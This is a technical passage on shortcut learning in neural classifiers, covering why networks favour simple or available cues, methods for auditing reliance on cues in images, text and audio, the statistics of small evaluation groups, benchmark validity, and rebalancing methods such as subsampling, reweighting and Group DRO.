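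In one experiment, networks learned from data with one simple input and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied almost entirely on the simple input. Shuffling its values across examples, with the other inputs left in place, reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded inputs instead barely affected their performance, even when there were 249 of them.

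Networks still preferred the simple input when using it lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple input allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each banded input allowed 100 percent. Networks trained without the simple input learned the bands and reached 100 percent. When the simple input was present, networks relied on it alone and stayed at about 95 percent, at every learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay the researchers tried.

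Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They joined handwritten 0s to photographs of cars, and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks. Four standard architectures trained on these pairs relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can still represent the photograph, the half they neglect, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed with probes on similar images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a procedure that finds networks that use the photograph on the same task, so the digit is not the only solution available to them.

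In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias differently, as dependence on only a few directions in the input space. They prove that networks with one hidden layer have this bias when a straight boundary can separate the classes, and they observe it in models trained on Waterbirds.

### Predictive features and available features

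A network may rely on a cue because the cue predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. They object that the "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two. In the two-input model, the cue has a predictivity of 95 percent, and the cue's size is a form of availability.

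To separate predictivity from availability, they generated data from two hidden features and varied how often each matched the label and how strongly each showed in the input. Some use of a correlated cue is statistically justified, so they counted as bias only a network's reliance on the cue beyond that of the best possible classifier for the same data. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the cue was 64 times as strong in the input as the intended feature, networks relied on it too much even though it matched the label 85 percent of the time and the intended feature 90 percent. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

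Linear models had little bias. This is consistent with the two-input calculation, in which the cue has more influence early in training but a linear model later corrects for it. Hermann and colleagues show theoretically that a two-layer network with a common non-linearity is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The effect appears only in a ninth-order derivative, after several approximations, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size in practice.

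In images, a feature's availability can be simply the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and it relied more on the larger object even when that object was less predictive. On images from Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on examples where the bird and background indicated different labels. These experiments changed availability directly, so they are stronger evidence of its effect than the observation that networks often use backgrounds.

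A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate once training starts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a cue's correlation with the label and found that availability rose with it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes variance in the raw data as a measure of what networks learn first. In its version of Colored MNIST, the main directions of variation in the pixels mostly reflect colour.

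### Averages before shapes

Another explanation is that networks learn simpler statistical differences between classes first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks begin with differences in means, for instance if one class has bluer images on average. They then learn differences in covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and later relations among three or more pixels. Refinetti and colleagues called this tendency a *distributional simplicity bias*. On this account, a network would learn a water background, which shifts the mean colour of an image, before the outline of a bird, which depends on relations among many pixels.

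Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the idea by showing networks at different stages of training artificial images that matched the low-order statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks classified these images well early in training but lost the ability later. The researchers also edited real images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training assigned them to that other class. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, found that removing the differences between class means from the training data consistently slowed learning, while removing differences in covariance had mixed effects.

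The order of learning might still have another cause. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may simply favour patterns that occur often in the data, and that low-order statistics happen to describe the frequent patterns in nature well.

### Where the explanations differ

All these accounts predict that a network will learn the Waterbirds background early. Water covers much of the image, a simple rule on colour can detect it, and it changes the class averages. Because the background has all three properties, it cannot be used to tell which matters most. The accounts make different predictions when a cue is simple but small. Size alone would favour a banded input over a simple one whose classes lie much closer together, but Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer still relies on the simple input.

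These explanations also differ on what happens to the intended feature as training continues. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it never affects the output. Gradient starvation implies that the network's response to it is weakened, and the work on low-order statistics implies that networks learn more complex patterns later in training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show that which feature training favours can depend on the share of examples where the cue conflicts with the label. In their data every input is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, which no linear rule can detect, and the third input is a cue that usually matches the label. They analyse a two-layer network, without treating it as linear, trained with gradient descent on small batches. The cue's weights first align with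 the output weights and then grow exponentially. Once the network classifies the examples where the cue matches the label with a large margin, this growth slows and the intended feature stays suppressed.

If the share of conflicting examples shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the agreeing examples and to 0 on the conflicting ones. This happens even when the network has enough data that it could learn the intended rule if the cue were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for the case where the share stays constant. It suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule, in a separate set of neurons, but also keeps the cue.

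The amount of data may matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule p, in bits, is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule, N the number of training examples and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer than the cue's and saves 0.1 bits per label. The cue is then cheaper below 10,000 examples and the intended rule above.

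With still more data, training can come to favour a complicated rule that combines the intended feature with additional cues, if those cues improve prediction further. More data can therefore first stop a network from relying on a simple cue and later lead it to rely on a complex one. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks, varying the number of watermark patterns to control their complexity. They report that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. The later switch results from fitting the data well. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise proves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test loss, so some reliance can improve predictions on data like the training data.

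### Cues in a handful of images

A cue doesn't have to be common for a classifier to learn it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to 1, 3, 5 or more training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

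When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, altering one to three training images clearly raised this share on all three datasets. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had more effect than small ones in a corner. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, but it fell significantly when the researchers added the pattern to all the test images.

An increase of 0.1 in a probability may not change the answer, and natural cues are rarely as distinctive as a fixed noise pattern. Still, the result shows that networks can learn even rare cues. It also fits the account of memorisation. If a pattern occurs only in three images of one class, no other examples conflict with it, and a network can use the pattern to memorise those images. Yang and colleagues found that weight decay and random noise added to the inputs both reduced the effect.

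### When a cue is harder than the intended feature

If a network uses whichever feature is easiest to learn, a cue that is harder to learn than the intended feature should do no harm, even if it predicts the label perfectly. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with pairs of images, one above the other. The bottom image was the intended feature, and the top image was a cue that always matched the label in training.

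Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by *prediction depth*. At each layer of a trained network, they classified an image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in that layer's representation. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this classification stops changing, so easy images have a low depth. After training a network on the image pairs, they blanked out the top image and measured accuracy on the bottom one.

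| Intended feature (mean depth) | Cue (mean depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
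| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

The harder cues had almost no effect, but using digits as a cue for clothing or Japanese characters left the network close to the 50 percent that guessing gives. The last result had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the four training runs, so an easier cue doesn't always displace the intended feature completely.

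How hard a cue is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which the position of a white patch predicts the label. An ordinary fully connected network can learn the position, and it fails when the patch moves. A network that processes patches of the image separately and combines them without regard to order cannot use the position, so it does not fail when the patch moves.

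The claim that only easier cues do harm is most likely to hold in the situation tested here, where the intended feature alone predicts the label perfectly and a harder cue adds nothing. If the intended feature leaves some labels uncertain, a harder cue can still lower the loss, and the theory of Marty and colleagues implies that a network with enough data will learn to use it.

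## Auditing a classifier for unintended cues

An auditor first lists the unintended cues that a classifier might be using and then measures how much it relies on each one. A correlation between a cue and the label is a reason to list the cue, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses it, because a network may ignore a pattern that predicts the label well. The measurements cover only the cues on the list, so they miss any cue left off it. Domain knowledge is a good starting point for the list. For example, a radiographer would think of scanners and metal markers. Several methods look for cues that nobody has suggested.

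### Clustering attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes such a map by working backwards from the class score. Each neuron j holds a share Rⱼ of the score and divides it among the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The pixel scores therefore add up to the class score, and a heatmap can display them over the image.

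A heatmap explains only one prediction. If that image doesn't contain the cue, the map can look sensible even though the classifier uses the cue elsewhere. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced together with their horse classifier, compares the maps of many images:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
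3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to sort the maps into clusters.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and inspect the images in them.

The horse pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tag, a copyright notice, in individual heatmaps, which highlighted the lower left corner of the picture instead of the horse. When they clustered the heatmaps of all the horse pictures, they found four strategies. The classifier used the horse and rider in some pictures and hurdles or other riding equipment in others. The other two strategies both used the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a picture of a car, as described earlier, confirmed that the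 classifier relied on it.

The clustering recovered a cue that the researchers already knew about and found a new one in the deep network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs. This network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the image to make it square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

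Delzer and Bender tried the method under harder conditions, with 1,000 images per dataset and only 10 in each of the smallest groups. On synthetic images of a small square, where the cue was background brightness, the clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the cue was a watermark that was usually more opaque on the smiling ones. The method assigned 30 of these images to one of the small groups, but only 20 percent of them belonged there. When gender was the cue for blond hair, the method produced no usable clusters.

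Standard clustering algorithms almost never worked in these experiments, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same clusters. The method seems to work only if the cue leaves a similar mark on many maps and the auditor can recognise what the images in a cluster have in common.

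### Cues in text

For text, a language model can propose candidate cues in a form that a computer can check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this and then tests whether a classifier uses the cues. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

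The pipeline removes the labels from training examples, shows the examples to a language model, and prompts it to list recurring surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short expression that is true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". A second model checks the expressions, and the first rewrites faulty ones. The pipeline then runs every expression on the data and keeps those that are true of texts with one label more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of patterns tested. The association between pattern and label must also appear in a separate part of the data.

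The word "never" is one candidate cue. It multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86 in MNLI, but that number describes the dataset rather than any classifier.

To test a classifier, the pipeline first selects examples that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it. If negation is associated with the label "contradiction", for example, these are sentence pairs that contain a negation and are not contradictions. If the classifier answers "contradiction" for 20 percent of these pairs and for 5 percent of comparable pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. Ravuru and Srivastava drop a candidate cue if the first rate is not significantly higher than the second.

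A higher rate isn't proof, because sentences with negations may differ in other ways. This first test can also miss reliance on the cue, because it uses training examples. A network that has memorised the conflicting ones will label them correctly even if it relies on the cue for new text. Held-out examples would avoid this problem.

The next test edits the text. A language model rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The expression itself checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. The pipeline then computes

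Δp = p(label associated with the cue | edited text) − p(same label | original text)

and averages it over the examples. If the average is clearly negative, removing the pattern made the classifier less inclined to give the associated label.

The pipeline selected ten patterns from MNLI, including negation and several kinds of word overlap between the two sentences, which earlier researchers had identified as cues. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely used language networks of similar design. Three patterns that BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same sentence pairs. One pattern, which paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had no confirmed effect on either network, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. An auditor who checked only correlations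 would have reported it as a cue the classifier used.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict the label because they express it. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. This is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but weaker evidence that it doesn't miss cues, because an edit that preserves the sentiment leaves other words from which the classifier can infer the sentiment.

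The pipeline can only find patterns that can be written as a true-or-false expression, so it misses cues such as a text's topic or style. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups in the official annotations but missed "male" and "female". Its edits can also fail to keep the correct label, as 6 did in a check of 100 accepted edits. When several patterns occurred in one text, the pipeline usually removed them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each one.

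### Cues in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, also put candidate cues into words, but start from what affects the classifier's output. They silence different combinations of 100-millisecond segments in a recording, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model to these results to estimate each segment's importance. They then silence everything except the most important tenth of the segments, and six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into concepts, and a concept is kept only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

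To test the pipeline, they planted cues by choosing which recordings to train on. In one dataset, every recording of applause also contained laughter. They trained a second classifier on applause without laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. Each score below is the average of a classifier's accuracy on recordings with the target sound and its accuracy on recordings without it.

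| Target and cue | Trained with the cue: tested with / without it | Trained without the cue: tested with / without it | What the pipeline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | "Continuous sound" |
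| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | No clock |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the cue, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these four had learned it. For liquids, the average fell by 0.268, which understates the effect. The non-target recordings were the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the target half, where the share of liquids recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

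The evidence that wind served as an unintended cue is weaker. Even the classifier trained without wind did better on bird recordings with wind than on those without it. Perhaps half of the drop in the other classifier's score therefore came from the windless recordings being harder, rather than from the missing cue.

Bolaños and colleagues report four successes out of five, but one of these is the dog classifier, which had not learned the clock cue. The pipeline named three of the four cues that classifiers did learn. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the recordings to work out what that meant. It also described some applause as an explosion and a small dog's whine as sneezing.

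The pipeline selects moments in time, so it will have trouble separating the target from a cue that sounds at the same time, such as a steady hum. It also keeps only concepts specific to one class, so it could discard a cue that two classes share.

### Measuring reliance on a named cue

If group labels exist, accuracy on each group is the easiest measure. It is more useful to compare groups with the same label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, because comparing waterbirds with landbirds would also pick up differences in how hard the birds are to recognise. A gap is still only indirect evidence that a network has learned to use the background, because networks trained on birds on plain grey backgrounds also did badly on the worst group.

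A counterfactual edit changes the cue and nothing else, so the change in output directly measures how much the classifier relies on the cue. For Waterbirds, the auditor can paste the same bird onto the other background. Each edit needs a control that disturbs the input about as much without changing the cue, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. The auditor should also average the effects of adding and removing a cue separately, because they can cancel out. If adding a watermark raises the score by 0.2 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the overall average is zero even though the classifier relies on the watermark.

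Some cues are hard to edit without changing other features. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) swaps backgrounds in Waterbirds but notes that gender and hairstyle in CelebA are linked in meaning, so a similar swap can't separate them. An edit that makes a blond woman look like a man will probably change her hair as well.

The auditor can also use a program to find edits. A counterfactual explainer searches for a small change to an image that changes the classifier's prediction. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the explainer changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark more opaque and leaving the mouth as it was, which suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark. The explainer must stay close to realistic images, because the smallest change that works is often invisible noise. The explainer that Delzer and Bender used does this with an image-generating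 model. It can also make several edits of the same image while preventing later ones from repeating earlier ones. These edits can reveal cues that were not on the list.

The third measure uses inputs that contain only the cue, like the bird feeders without hummingbirds. A two-class classifier has to answer "waterbird" or "landbird" even for an empty lake, so a single answer means little. The auditor should compare the classifier's answers on many empty lakes with its answers on many empty forests. If the classifier ignores the background, the two sets of answers should not differ systematically.

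Testing a classifier on inputs that contain only the cue can give a different result from editing the cue in normal examples, because only the edit tests the cue's effect when the intended feature is present. Late in the training of the two-input model from the previous section, the cue still contributed to the score, but the intended feature outweighed it in every example. The cue would therefore decide the predicted class of an input that contained nothing else, but reversing it in a normal example would not change the prediction.

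### Why a probe does not measure reliance

A probe shows that a cue is decodable, but the last layer may give it no weight, as explained earlier.

Using the probe's weights as a concept vector v and measuring how fast the class score changes along v only partly fixes this. Delzer and Bender describe this measure, the gradient of the score multiplied by v. It describes the classifier, but the probe's weights can point in the wrong direction.

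Suppose a representation has two entries, h₁ = q + n and h₂ = n, where q is the cue and n is unrelated variation. The best linear probe for q subtracts h₂ from h₁ to cancel n, so its weights are (1, −1). A class score of h₁ + h₂ doesn't change when the representation moves in that direction, but it rises by 1 when the cue goes from 0 to 1, because h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ stays the same.

An alternative concept vector is the covariance between h and q divided by the variance of q. Here it equals (1, 0), the direction in which the cue moves the representation. The auditor should compute it from examples of a single class. Across classes, the cue is correlated with the intended feature, so the vector would mix the two.

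### How many examples an audit needs

Groups of conflicting examples are often too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation set held 200 images, with only 2 in each of the smallest groups. Measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70 percent on these images has a 49 percent chance of getting both right and a 9 percent chance of getting both wrong. A classifier with a true accuracy of 22 percent will still get both right about one time in twenty.

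Choosing between classifiers on this basis is hardly more reliable. If one has a true accuracy of 90 percent on the group and another has 50 percent, the worse one will match or beat the better one's score in about 35 percent of comparisons.

For larger groups, the 95 percent interval around a measured accuracy p on n examples is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The smallest group in Delzer and Bender's test set for blond hair had 165 images. At a measured accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 165) = 0.036, so the 95 percent confidence interval is 7 points either side, from 63 to 77 percent. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 images. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, a random sample would need 90,000 images to include that many, so it is better to deliberately collect examples in which the cue and the label conflict.

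Small differences between classifiers need the same caution. An uncorrected network from Delzer and Bender classified 38.2 percent of that group correctly (63 images), and one attempt at correction lowered this to 35.8 percent (59 images). Even if the two networks disagreed on only four images, all four disagreements would favor the same network by chance about one time in eight. The difference is therefore no evidence that the correction did harm.

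Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If a classifier is 80 percent accurate on each of four groups and the test has 50 images per group, the lowest of the four measured accuracies averages about 74 percent. The auditor should therefore report every group's accuracy and size. Confidence intervals for these accuracies also apply to only one trained network, and retraining from a different starting point can change the result.

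Counterfactual edits partly avoid the shortage of images in the small groups. The auditor can change the background of any bird, including the thousands in the large groups, and compare the classifier's output on the original and edited images.

### Whether the benchmarks are valid

Claims that a training method removes reliance on unintended cues usually rest on benchmarks, which are datasets with a fixed measure for ranking methods. Waterbirds and CelebA are still among the standard ones, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses both. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used published results for 22 methods to check whether such benchmarks agree. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds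 were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To say how similar two problems are, they compute

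K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. A high K means the reweighting makes the worst group much easier to predict, so the cue was a major part of the difficulty. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++, where the cue was apparently not the main problem.

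Bell and colleagues then measured how quickly agreement between benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows. Waterbirds and CelebA were among the best by this measure. ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, failed all three requirements, and MultiNLI (MNLI) failed the third. They don't fault MultiNLI itself, which was designed for another purpose.

A good score on the third requirement is compatible with the weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA, because their values of K are far apart and the theory predicts that they will disagree. Success on one dataset is therefore limited evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about a hospital's X-rays.

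The validity scores are uncertain because each depends on comparisons with only a few other datasets. One of these is Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues made by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. They intended it as a check, but results on such a close copy are likely to agree with results on Waterbirds, which may raise the Waterbirds score.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their test, this strategy was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, compared with choosing by an average over benchmarks. But it never won by much more than one point, and on one dataset it did almost eight points worse than the best alternative. The advice is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

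*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a later study of 56 AI benchmarks, points out that comparing a new benchmark with an old one proves little if the old one is invalid. It compares sets of benchmarks that are meant to measure the same concept, and finds that safety benchmarks often produce rankings that agree only weakly. Bell and colleagues reduce the risk of relying on an invalid benchmark by first excluding those that fail their other two requirements, but they still have no independent ground truth.

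*SpurLens* (2025) questions whether Waterbirds is a good test for models that answer questions about images. These models were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so their mistakes may come from the artificial look of the pasted birds rather than from the background. Still, all the models the paper examined did worse when the background did not match the bird, which the paper interprets as reliance on the background.

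The datasets also have problems. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the Waterbirds validation set, as well as in the test set. Developers can therefore tune their methods on many conflicting examples, which they could not do if their validation set had only 2. Some of CelebA's attribute labels are inconsistent or wrong, as Delzer and Bender note, so some images may be in the wrong group. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA's binary gender labels, which were chosen by annotators rather than the people pictured, and say that nobody should use the dataset for benchmarking.

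### Signs that an audit has failed

If an unintended cue could be spread over the whole image, a heatmap that looks right is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier, but not which property of those parts it used. In Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, one hospital's images are pinker and another's more purple. A heatmap that highlights the cells could come from a network that uses their shape or from one that uses their colour. Like these colour differences, the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied have no particular location.

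Spectral Relevance Analysis can sometimes separate such overlapping cues if it uses maps from deeper layers, which people cannot read directly. How the maps look is a poor guide to whether this will work. On CelebA, Delzer and Bender found that heatmaps that made sense to them did not produce useful clusters, while rougher maps of the synthetic squares often did. A more direct check is to recolour or recompress the whole image. If the prediction changes, the classifier is using a cue that the heatmap did not show, even if the heatmap looked reassuring.

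Cues that nobody thought to test are harder to notice. One sign of such a cue is a loss of accuracy at a new hospital that remains after the auditor has accounted for every cue on the list. Differences in patients or labelling rules could also cause this loss, so it is a reason to search further but doesn't prove that the classifier uses another cue.

Unexpected clusters are another sign of unintended cues. Delzer and Bender wanted to separate the Camelyon17 images by hospital, but the clustering grouped together a few images with a black bar across part of the picture. In that sample, all of them showed healthy tissue. On CelebA, they wanted to separate the images by gender, but the clusters often formed by background colour instead. They had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how the classifiers performed on the groups these cues define.

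## Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

After an audit shows that a classifier relies on a cue, the developer can try to break the correlation that made the cue useful. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the bird only because conflicting examples are rare, so giving those examples more influence in training weakens the correlation. Methods for doing this differ mainly in the group labels they require. Some need a group label for every training example, and others only for a smaller held-out set. All of them need some conflicting examples, so they can't help when the cue and the label always agree in the data.

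### Subsampling and reweighting by group

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest one. The smallest group in Waterbirds is the 56 waterbirds on land, so training uses 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, less than 5 percent. In this set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

Reweighting keeps all the examples but multiplies the loss on each one by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data. In the 49/1/1/49 data from the first section, a conflicting example gets a weight of 100 and any other example gets a weight of about 2, so the four groups count equally. Sampling training batches so that each group is equally likely to be drawn has the same effect.

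Reweighting has the advantage of discarding no data, but it can stop working in a network large enough to memorise its training set. Once the network fits every training example confidently, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying them by 49 has little effect. This argument has an exact version for linear models. Sagawa and colleagues explained in 2020 that if a linear model can fit all the examples and trains for long enough without regularisation, it converges to the same decision boundary with or without the weights.

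Reweighting and subsampling have different effects in the two-input model with private inputs. In that model, 50 of the 1,000 training examples were conflicting, and a new conflicting example had a margin of −0.19. Reweighting doesn't change the requirement that every training example have a margin of at least 1, so the margin on the new example stays at −0.19. After subsampling to 50 examples of each kind, using the cue makes the 50 conflicting examples harder to fit by as much as it makes the other 50 easier, so the cue's contribution falls to zero. The intended feature contributes 0.20, so a new example from any group has a margin of 0.20 and gets the right answer.

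Real networks behave similarly. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subsample containing 3.4 percent of the images. The network's worst-group error was 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best reweighted network, which was the narrowest they tried. Average error was about 11 percent for both.

Reweighting can still work if something prevents the network from fitting all the training data. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven methods on four benchmarks, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. When they considered only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group but by only 1.5 for subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is much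 faster. They note that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, since a short run repeats the rare examples many times but draws only some of the common ones.

### Group DRO

Reweighting by group size treats small groups as the difficult ones, which isn't always true. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to deep networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, sets the weights by loss instead. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g when the network has parameters θ. The objective is

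min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

The network should have the lowest possible loss on whichever group is worst. An equivalent form is

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms agree because no mixture of groups has a higher loss than its worst group. The second form leads to an algorithm that adjusts the weights and the network in turn:

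1. Draw a group g at random, and an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by q_g.

To see how fast the weights move, suppose that we update all four groups at once, starting from equal weights with η = 0.5.

| Group | Share of the data | Loss | Weight before rescaling | New weight |
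|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 0.1 | 0.25 × e^0.05 = 0.263 | 13.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 2 | 0.25 × e^1 = 0.680 | 36.1% |
| Landbird on water | 1% | 2 | 0.25 × e^1 = 0.680 | 36.1% |
| Landbird on land | 49% | 0.1 | 0.25 × e^0.05 = 0.263 | 13.9% |

After one update, the two conflicting groups hold about 72 percent of the weight, although they make up only 2 percent of the examples. They now account for 98 percent of the total loss, compared with 29 percent in ordinary training. A second update with the same losses would raise their weight to 87 percent. If the network then learns these groups so well that the other two have higher losses, weight moves back to the other two. Step sizes can be smaller in practice. With the value of 0.1 that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used, one update gives the conflicting groups 55 percent of the weight. The algorithm changes the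 weights gradually because an earlier one, which picked only the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable.

Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so Group DRO has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to prevent a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly (10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds) or by stopping training early, in this case after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

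| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on these groups. A network that can't fit everything minimises its average loss by fitting the common examples and not the rare ones, and the Group DRO objective prevents this.

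Small groups also generalise less well. In the Waterbirds network trained with Group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group, but by only 1.0 on the largest. A low training loss on 56 images is weak evidence of a low test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues added a correction that depends on the number n_g of training examples in the group:

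min over θ of max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ].

The constant C must be tuned. The best value on the Waterbirds validation set was C = 2, which gives a correction of 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 = 0.03 for landbirds on land. If the two groups have the same training loss, the method counts the smaller group's loss as 0.23 higher and keeps prioritizing that group. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. At C = 4, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

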